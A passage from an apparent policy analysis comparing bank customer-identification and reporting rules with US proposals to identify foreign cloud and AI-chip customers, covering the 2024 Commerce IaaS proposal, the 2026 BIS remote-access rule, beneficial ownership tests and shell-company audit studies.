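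The thief with the nurse's details would benefit from this design. Once the provider accepts the applicant as an American, the rule no longer requires it to keep records on the account or repeat the checks. Commerce also asked whether providers should have to delete data on accounts that belong exclusively to US persons. A hacker therefore has good reason to steal an American identity in particular, because the resulting account would be less closely documented than an honest foreigner's.

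Verifying everyone would remove that advantage. Commenters on Commerce's first notice, in 2021, generally supported verifying all prospective customers, but Commerce followed the executive order behind the proposal, which concerned foreign persons. A universal check would cost more and would reach many Americans who have nothing to do with foreign hacking, but providers would not have to decide someone's legal status before knowing who they are.

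### Annual certification and the way out of it

Examiners inspect banks on site. Banks must also give FinCEN a copy of their AML program on request, according to the eCFR, but the CIP rule doesn't require an annual filing. The US cloud proposal would have required providers to certify their customer identification programs to Commerce every year, and new providers to do so before accepting their first foreign customer.

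In its certification, the provider would describe how it verifies foreign customers and detects attacks, give its number of customers, and list its foreign resellers. For each foreign account still unverified, it would state when it opened the account, what it is doing to verify the customer, and when it will close the account if that fails. Each year it would attest that it had updated the program for new services and threats and had tracked how often verification failed. Commerce could request the written program, which the provider would have to supply within ten days, and could order an audit and recommend changes.

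These filings would give Commerce a view of the whole industry that no bank regulator gets from the CIP rule alone. They would not include false identities that passed verification, so a provider that verifies badly might report very few failures and appear more reliable than a careful competitor. The certification would also not give Commerce the names of ordinary customers. Providers would keep those names until investigators asked for them, although they would have a separate duty to report foreign customers' large AI training runs.

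A provider could avoid the identification duties by setting up what Commerce called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would look for and respond to "red flags", or signs of possible malicious activity, such as a suspicious identity document, unusual account behaviour or a warning from the police. It might respond by calling the customer, changing the passwords, suspending the account or, if the circumstances justified it, doing nothing. Senior management or the board would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to keep it up to date.

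The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each application for an exemption after consulting the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs and send an annual update, and could lose the exemption at any time.

Under the bank CIP rule, regulators may exempt a bank or a type of account, but a bank cannot gain an exemption by being good at spotting fraud. Commerce's exemption makes more sense for hacking than it would for laundering, because the deterrence program addresses the use of stolen American identities. A server that starts scanning a power company's network looks suspicious regardless of who rented it. But an exempt provider gives up the record of who the customer was, which investigators need once the attacker has moved elsewhere.

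In deciding whether to grant the exemption, the Secretary would consider whether the provider voluntarily supplies forensic information to law enforcement and whether it joins an industry group that shares data on threats. A provider that wants to keep its exemption may therefore find it hard to refuse a request for customer data, even one it could lawfully refuse.

### Cutting off a customer or a country

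The proposal's "special measures" have the same name as the Treasury's powers against money laundering under the PATRIOT Act. A heading in Commerce's draft also echoes that law by referring to countries and persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

Commerce could prohibit or put conditions on a foreign person's accounts if that person has a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of offering services that attackers use. If a significant number of people in a foreign country do either, Commerce could restrict the accounts of anyone located there. The Secretary would first consider factors such as how much legitimate business the measure would disrupt, whether the United States has a legal assistance treaty with the country, and whether American providers would suffer a significant competitive disadvantage.

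A measure would last up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it. According to Commerce's explanation, the determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation gives providers at least 180 days before they must act. Hackers who change servers within days could move long before then. The power would work better against a foreign reseller that keeps supplying attackers, because a business with customers and contracts cannot disappear as easily. Using it against a whole country would also shut out hospitals and universities there.

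Providers that ignored any of these duties could face civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. Commerce expected to reserve criminal penalties largely for knowing or intentional violations.

### Objections and replies

Commerce received 21 comments on its 2021 notice and answered them in the 2024 proposal. Some commenters predicted that the scheme would fail because capable hackers would evade identity checks. Commerce responded with flexible procedures that providers could adjust to new threats. This flexibility may help against forged foreign documents, but it does little against a convincing false American identity. A better argument for the check is that attackers must spend money and time on false identities, and each one leaves payment records and contact details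 to follow. It is doubtful that this would slow a well-funded intelligence service much.

Most commenters also worried about cost. Commerce dropped the national identification number, allowed risk-based programs and offered the exemption. Others opposed any exemption, arguing that it would defeat the purpose of the order. Commerce kept the exemption and asked for suggestions on good practice.

Some commenters wanted assurance that the data collection would comply with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce replied that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by an exemption. Names, home addresses and IP logs are personal data under European law, so Commerce's answer depends largely on the exemptions. The draft required providers to restrict access to the records, for example by encrypting them, and to keep them for at least two years.

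Commenters also argued that the rule should not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and Commerce agreed. This exclusion addressed a complaint about the reach of American law but left a gap, since a foreign customer could open an account with a subsidiary instead. Other commenters warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Commerce responded by making competitive harm one of the factors the Secretary must weigh.

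The second round of comments closed on 29 April 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, argued that cybersecurity best practices would work better than customer identification and supported the deterrence programs. It wanted Commerce to split the proposal in two, because the customer checks and the AI provisions came from different executive orders and each deserved its own consultation. ITIF, a technology think tank, accepted the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that defects in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

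The commenters included smaller firms as well as the giant cloud companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group whose members are mostly small or medium-sized firms, including web hosts and data centres. An analysis published in Lawfare the day comments closed predicted concern abroad, too, about privacy, other countries' dependence on American technology firms and the reach of American law beyond US borders.

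### Legal basis and status in late 2026

According to FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*, the bank rule implements section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act. A president cannot repeal that section without Congress. The cloud proposal had a weaker legal basis in two executive orders, both of which relied on IEEPA and on a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

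Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office. The order, published as the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and created the special measures. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the training-run reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented his order to Congress as a further step in addressing the same national emergency.

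Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. This removed the presidential instruction behind the AI provisions but left the 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, in place. The draft regulation's list of legal authorities includes 13984 but not 14110, so Commerce could still have finished the basic identification rule under the older order. Splitting the proposal, as the Chamber had asked, would have made that easier.

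Commerce does not appear to have done so. In April 2024 observers expected a final rule by the end of that year. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, still listed Commerce as processing the comments. Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three priority rules for BIS, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones, but not the cloud proposal. The list covers only the most important rules, so the omission does not amount to a withdrawal. As of December 2026 the proposal appears to be dormant. Commerce has neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal, and it has not officially answered the objections of 2024.

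The measures that have moved forward since then rely on export controls. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Morrison Foerster explains that the 2026 remote-access rule works through chip licences. Neither measure is designed to identify a hacker who rents a single ordinary server for a weekend.

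Banking-style identification has meanwhile continued to spread within finance. In June 2026 FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, proposed requiring companies that issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, to have a customer identification program (CIP) (*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

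## Reporting thresholds, splitting, and the 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a provider would have had to check a foreign customer's identity regardless of what the account cost. Other duties have a trigger. A size-triggered duty applies once a measurable quantity, such as cash or computing power, passes a fixed number, even if nothing looks wrong. A suspicion-triggered duty applies when a firm has reason to suspect unlawful activity. A size-triggered duty is easy to apply and does not imply wrongdoing, but customers can know exactly how much they can do without attracting attention. Much of the law on cash reporting therefore deals with customers who stay just below the threshold.

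### Counting cash

The $10,000 cash report, formally a currency transaction report, covers withdrawals and exchanges as well as deposits. A bank has 15 days to send FinCEN the form, which lists the amount, the account, the person making the transaction and anyone that person is acting for. A deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report. A $50,000 wire transfer doesn't need one either, because the requirement covers only notes and coins.

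The aggregation rules stop customers from avoiding a report by making several trips. A bank must treat all its branches as one and add up the day's cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person. Suppose the car-wash owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and sends an employee to another with $5,000 in the afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are for the owner, it reports $11,000. Cash in and cash out count separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal would not trigger a report. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

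Deciding which transactions to add together is harder when one person owns several companies. FinCEN's 2012 guidance lets a bank presume that separately incorporated businesses with the same owner are separate customers. The presumption fails if the businesses do not operate independently, for example because they share staff and pay each other's bills.

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but they can exempt some customers, including listed companies, government bodies and established businesses that regularly handle a lot of cash, such as supermarkets. Financial firms still filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The threshold dates from the early 1970s, when $10,000 bought what more than $70,000 buys now. Because it hasn't risen with inflation, a rule that once covered only very large sums now applies to purchases such as a used car bought with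 cash.

### Splitting as a crime

Aggregation works only within one bank and one day. If the car-wash owner takes $6,000 to one bank and $5,000 to another, neither bank has to report it. Structuring, the crime of arranging cash transactions to evade the reporting duty, covers this gap. It can involve one bank or several, on one day or many, and no bank needs to have received more than $10,000 on any day. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

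Splitting is criminal when its purpose is to avoid a report. A baker can legally deposit $9,000 every evening if that is what the shop took in, but commits a crime by holding back $2,000 to stay under the reporting threshold, even if all the money came from selling bread.

Waldemar Ratzlaf's case tested what a customer must know to be guilty of structuring. Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks so that the banks would not report the cash. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1994 because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress amended the law the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove that a customer knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it, but not that the customer knew evasion was a crime.

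The structuring offence has caught many people who were not hiding any other crime. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that tax investigators had enforced the law mainly against people with legally earned money. Congress has since restricted the tax authorities' power to seize money in structuring cases.

A bank that suspects structuring must also consider filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), so a customer who splits transactions to avoid a cash report may prompt a SAR instead. The cash threshold works as well as it does because banks must add up a customer's transactions and report suspicious ones, and because structuring is a crime. Thresholds for computing power have much less support of this kind.

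### Reporting large training runs

The 2024 cloud proposal contained the closest equivalent to a cash report for compute. A US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider would have had to tell the Commerce Department when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. It would have had 15 days to file the report, as banks do for cash transactions. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices.

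This duty depended only partly on size. A provider would also have had to judge whether the customer was training a model and what the model might be able to do, whereas a bank teller can count banknotes without asking what they are for.

Commerce left the technical threshold to later interpretive rules. Until it wrote them, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 supplied an interim test, which covered a model that met both of these conditions:

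- Its training required more than 10²⁶ operations.
- The training took place on a cluster in a single data centre, with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

The second condition would have exempted some very large runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to meet the condition. A developer with 60,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would pass 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks, but the interim test would not have covered the run because the cluster was too small. It also would not have covered a larger run divided between two buildings in different cities.

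A provider would also have had to decide whether to count the maximum number of operations possible in the chip time it billed or its own estimate of the number performed. For 10,000 H100s rented for 120 days, the maximum is about 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold, but at 40 percent of top speed the total is about 4.1 × 10²⁵. A provider that used the maximum would report many customers whose actual use was well below the threshold, while one that used its own estimate could miss a customer with unusually efficient software.

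A customer could also train a model to 6 × 10²⁵ operations with one provider, then copy it and finish training with another. The total would exceed 10²⁶ operations, but each provider would know only its own share. The proposal did not make it a specific crime to split a run to stay below the threshold, and detecting this would probably require providers to share information.

The threshold now looks too high. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic is American, so the proposal would not have covered its runs, but a foreign developer with similar methods could have produced comparable models without triggering a report. A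 threshold of 10²⁵, which the European Union's AI Act uses to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would catch more such models, along with many that are far from the frontier.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders' poor estimates somewhat strengthen the case for getting figures from providers. But a government that wants to know which models are powerful would learn more by testing them than by counting operations.

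The 2024 proposal is dormant, and the compute threshold now in force comes from export law.

### When renting a chip was not exporting it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long treated rented computing as outside its rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014. It also considered that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

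This made sense when the regulations were mostly about keeping goods and designs from the wrong people. A customer who rents a chip doesn't receive the chip or learn how to make one, but does get the results of the computation, which are the reason an AI developer wants a chip.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how firms such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used the gap to build data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sell the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed of passing on the chips themselves.

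*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), places a condition on chip exports rather than redefining rental as an export. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS will consider applications case by case.

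"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a firm deliberately avoids the facts. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are.

The condition stays with the chips after delivery. Suppose an operator in Portugal imports 2,000 H100s to serve European universities, and two years later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. The new use requires a licence even though the chips have not moved. The data centre's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer may be the one who needs it. Morrison Foerster adds that the duty can fall on a firm that had no part in the original sale, and that building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove it. Export law usually disregards a small share of American content in a foreign product, but this rule does not.

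Tying the duty to exports leaves a gap. The licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is not involved in any of these, so the rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents that chip. The Remote Access Security Act, if it became law, would let BIS close this gap.

### Twelve million units of processing performance

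BIS measures a "significant" volume of compute in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 758 H100s. For Nvidia's later B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the threshold is about 333 chips.

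The limit applies at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. WhiteFibre's supercluster looks like a clear case. The company joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of optical fibre, and customers can use them as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

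The table applies the limit to one Chinese customer renting H100s.

| What the customer rents | TPP counted together | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 chips at one data centre | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 chips at one data centre | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two linked data centres | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two unlinked data centres | 6,332,800 at each | No |

The customer has the same 800 chips in each of the last two rows. The remote-access rule adds up chips according to how the buildings are connected, so a company that operates both data centres may not have to combine the two rentals, even if it sends the customer a single bill. A bank would have to combine deposits at two branches, because it adds up cash according to whose it is. BIS could largely close this gap by counting everything one operator supplies to one customer, though customers could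 still use two operators, just as cash depositors can use two banks.

Export law forbids acting with intent to evade its rules, but it has no specific offence for splitting a rental, as banking law does for splitting a deposit ("structuring"). American prosecutors would also struggle to reach a Chinese customer who rents from two foreign operators. The operators are easier to reach because they want more American chips, but each might honestly know of only 400 of the chips the customer rents.

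Unlinked data centres are less useful for training, which normally needs very fast connections between chips, but this handicap is shrinking. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which separate clusters train one model and exchange updates only about once every 500 steps. A customer could run such software over ordinary internet connections between two data centres that the operators had never linked. It is unclear whether the customer's software would make them "linked", which could determine whether the limit on a large training run is effective.

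The definition may also be too broad. Large cloud companies routinely balance workloads and copy data between regions for reliability. If that meets the definition, a provider might have to count small rentals on three continents together. Accounts of the rule also differ on whose rentals count. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to compute supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, while the law firm's summary refers to "companies". If customers are counted together, two unrelated Chinese start-ups with 400 chips each at one data centre would exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how rentals are added up among the main issues for industry to raise before comments close on 19 January 2027. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

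### What fits under the limit

The TPP limit measures capacity, meaning how fast a customer can compute at any moment. The 10²⁶ threshold measured a total. A customer with 750 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need

10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁸ seconds

to reach that total, or more than ten and a half years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the time, which would still be hopelessly slow. The 2026 rule therefore begins to apply at a much smaller scale than the 2024 report would have.

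The limit still allows useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model with 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same TPP but slower connections. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, which is about 32.4 million TPP and well over the limit. With 757 H800s, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months. V3 is now far behind the best models, but the calculation suggests that the limit would mostly delay a patient developer rather than stop one. As training methods improve, developers will be able to train better models in the same five months.

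In addition to training, BIS wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and a limit on capacity suits that purpose better. The number of users a model can serve at once depends on how many chips are running it, and a company cannot make up for having too few by waiting. But a customer that rented 10,000 chips for an afternoon would far exceed the limit while doing too little computing to train anything important.

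For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS relies on the chips' destination instead of this limit. It now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to these countries because it sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Dividing new chips among small Malaysian data centres would therefore not avoid a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports, which Stan says are monthly. BIS has also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

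### Ninety days for existing customers

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre that was already supplying more than the limit to covered companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".

This threat's force depends on whether the operator wants to buy more chips. An operator that plans to expand can hardly risk being cut off by Nvidia, but one that has all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese customers and accept the consequences while its equipment remains competitive. BIS might still claim that continued service is a violation. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as making "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements were legal, so some operators may also face questions about service they provided before November.

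BIS also has to process the applications, and it may not have wanted that job. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally does this work. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal this showed that Commerce had resisted publication until the White House forced it. McGuire was drawing an inference from a press release, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also accused Commerce of obstructing action on Megaspeed. Case-by-case review gives a reluctant agency wide discretion to approve or delay licences.

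### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. With this exemption, Chinese shopping and video apps can run them in foreign data centres to serve customers around the world without a licence, and BIS avoids having to review a large number of licence applications.

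Bank exemptions from cash reporting depend mainly on who the customer is. Once a bank confirms that a customer is a supermarket, it can expect large cash deposits. The recommender exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and the same customer may have both exempt and restricted uses for them. For example, a Chinese social media company with 5,000 H100s in Portugal might use them to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

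The data centre's bill would look the same whether the customer used the chips for a recommender system or a language model. Its engineers might notice differences in how the chips communicate or use memory, but recommender systems increasingly share their basic design with language models, so these signs may not be reliable. The operator could ask the customer to certify the use, charge separately for machines reserved for recommendations, or demand access to the software. Customers would probably resist sharing their software, and certification would rely on their honesty.

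## Beneficial ownership: who stands behind a company

Before a data centre can apply the 2026 remote-access rule, it must find out whether a customer has a parent company in China. Banks face a similar problem when a company opens an account, because the name on the account may reveal little about who owns the money.

A company's legal owner is the person or company listed on its register of shareholders. Its beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. A controller runs the company and need not own any of it. In the car-wash scheme, the dealer might pay a cousin to hold the consulting company's shares and hire a retired bookkeeper as its director. The cousin is then the legal owner and also a nominee, someone who holds shares or an office on another person's behalf. The bookkeeper appears to be the controller, while the dealer is the beneficial owner but isn't named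 on any of the papers.

### The two tests in the 2016 rule

FinCEN's 2016 due diligence rule covers corporations, limited liability companies, general partnerships and similar foreign entities. The text, in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, sets two tests for deciding whom a company must name:

- Ownership: every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the equity.
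- Control: one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as its chief executive or treasurer.

A company must name a controller even if nobody owns 25 percent. At most four people can own that much, so the bank records between one and five people, including the controller. It collects the same details for each as it would for an individual customer.

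To calculate an indirect stake, the bank multiplies the shares along each chain of ownership and adds up the chains:

indirect stake = (share × share × …) + (share × share × …) + …

FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* give an example in which companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60 percent of A, so his indirect stake in the customer is 30 percent and the customer must name him. Betty owns the other 40 percent of A and a third of B, which gives her 20 + 16⅔ = 36⅔ percent. Carl and Diane each own a third of B, or 16⅔ percent of the customer, so the customer does not have to name them.

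Multiplying ownership stakes through a chain of companies can hide who controls the customer. Suppose a woman owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of a second company, which in turn owns 51 percent of the customer. She can outvote everyone else at every level, but her indirect stake is only 0.51³, or about 13 percent. The customer could name its chief executive as controller and leave her off the form.

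People can also avoid being named by holding their stake through a trust. If a trust owns a quarter of the customer, the rule treats the trustee as the owner, and the bank need not record the trust's beneficiaries. If the trustee is a law firm, the bank may not have to name any individual under the ownership test. Non-profit companies and some investment funds have to name only a controller. Companies listed in the United States and most regulated financial firms are exempt from the rule, and when one of them holds a stake in a customer, the bank need not identify the people who own that firm. These firms already answer to other regulators, so their exemption is easier to defend than the treatment of trusts.

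### Taking the customer's word

The person opening the account certifies the list of owners to the best of their knowledge. The bank then verifies the identity of each person on the list, and can use a photocopy of a passport to do so. FinCEN says the bank may rely on what the customer's representative says, without independently investigating the ownership structure, unless the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call the information into question.

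A bank checks that the person named as a company's owner exists, but does not have to check that he owns the company. FinCEN makes customers responsible for naming their ultimate owners instead of nominees or "straw men". If a dealer's representative lists the dealer's cousin as the owner, and the cousin has a valid passport, the bank can comply fully with the rule and still record the wrong owner.

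A stricter duty would be hard to meet, because share registers are mostly private and a bank has few independent records to compare with the form. The form is still of some use after a crime, because it gives investigators someone to question and, if false, is evidence against the person who signed it.

Ownership information also goes out of date. Banks don't have to refresh it at routine reviews, and they didn't have to collect it for accounts opened before 11 May 2018 unless something later raised a concern. Until February 2026, they did have to identify the owners again each time a company opened another account. Under a FinCEN order issued that month, they need to identify the owners only when a company opens its first account, when they learn of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it.

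On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed making this relief permanent. The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change, seeing little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. The American Bankers Association strongly supported the February order, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). They are surely right about a bakery opening its third account. The change matters more when a company has been sold, because a launderer who buys an old company with a clean banking record could open a second account at the company's bank without certifying the new owner, unless the bank notices the sale. Comments on the proposal, which also deals with immigration status, are due by 19 January 2027.

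### Asking strangers for an anonymous company

A false ownership form would be harder to use if the firm that created the company had already checked who was buying it. These firms, called corporate service providers, file the paperwork for new companies and sell the companies for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. International standards require that authorities be able to find out who owns a company, which in practice depends largely on these providers asking buyers for identification.

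In *Global Shell Games*, three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether providers ask customers for identification. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they emailed 3,773 providers in 182 countries, sending more than 7,400 emails in all. They found the providers through web searches, and nearly half were American. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the customer would need, and mentioned tax, liability and a wish for confidentiality.

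The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email, so that differences in the replies would reflect the wording. In the control version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, the sender was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), raised the prospect of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

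A provider complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, and partly if it asked for weaker identification. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for identification. The table gives the results for the main versions as percentages of the emails sent.

| Sample and email | Emails | No ID | Weaker ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
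| International, control | 1,118 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| International, corruption | 429 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| International, terrorism | 425 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| International, extra payment | 381 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| US, control | 829 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 72.6 |
| US, corruption | 533 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 78.2 |
| US, terrorism | 557 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 82.2 |
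| US, tax authority named | 553 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 79.9 |

In 22 percent of the replies across both samples, the provider asked for no identification. The figure was 41.5 percent in the American sample and 16.5 percent in the international one. Only 10 of the 1,722 providers in the American sample asked for certified documents.

Findley and his co-authors also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach to get one offer of an anonymous company. It is 1 divided by the share of approaches that produce such an offer. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in developed countries, so anonymous companies were easiest to get in the countries that had done the most to write the rules. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. American incorporation services did worse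 than providers in every ranked country except Kenya. Because developing countries did better than developed ones, the researchers concluded that the rules are not especially expensive to enforce.

Providers paid little attention to the risk of corruption. They offered anonymous companies to the customer from Uzbekistan about as often as to the one from Norway. They were also less likely to ask the corrupt-looking customer for certified documents, which Findley and colleagues find especially worrying, but most of that gap comes from providers that did not answer him. Among those that replied, 33 percent asked him for certified documents, compared with 34 percent for the control. It is safer to conclude that the providers who replied ignored the risk. They were somewhat more careful about terrorism.

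Providers that never replied might have been refusing the request. To check, the researchers sent them a harmless question, and more than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Some of it did, however, because the emails were assigned at random and the corruption email drew about nine percentage points fewer replies than the control.

Citing the FATF rules to providers made little difference, even with a mention of penalties. Naming the Internal Revenue Service, though, cut the share of approaches to American providers that led to an anonymous offer from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Allred, Findley and colleagues analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that providers in tax havens did respond to references to international law. Providers seem to respond to authorities they expect to hear from, so a duty on compute providers may have little effect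 without a regulator they take seriously.

The researchers never bought a company, so a provider that asked for no identification by email might still have required a passport before filing the papers. Providers that appear in web searches may not be typical. The United States did not license or regulate these providers, so the American results mostly show that firms fell short of an international standard, not that they broke American law.

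### A second round, and a test of banks

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the first round with a repeat in 2020–21 that made about 5,400 approaches. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while the share that led to a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so small changes may mean nothing. Still, the results show no improvement, although countries passed company transparency laws in the decade between the rounds.

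The 2022 paper also compares the first-round results with a score for each jurisdiction's laws. Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more careful providers, but the scores accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in behaviour. Among the major centres, providers in the United States fell furthest short of the care expected from the country's laws.

Banks should be better at checking customers than company sellers are, since they have had explicit duties to do so for decades and examiners enforce those duties. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) created real shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless.

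The banks treated them almost the same in replying, offering services and identifying the owners. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that the banks knowingly accepted risk for profit. Findley and colleagues think staff may have followed the same script for everyone out of habit. Some of these banks might have checked more carefully once an application was under way. Even so, the finding raises a concern about Egan and Heim's compute scheme, which relies on providers to recognise customers who fit a "high-risk" profile.

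### The American register

Congress tried to give banks and investigators a way to check companies' claims about who owns them. The Corporate Transparency Act, part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to a FinCEN register. Law enforcement agencies could search the register, and a bank could consult it with the customer's consent.

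A match between the register and a bank's form would not have proved that either was true, because the same person could lie on both. Unchecked filings can be unreliable. Findley and colleagues found an entry in Britain's public register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. A register can still expose a customer who gives the bank and the government different answers, and prosecutors can bring charges over a false filing.

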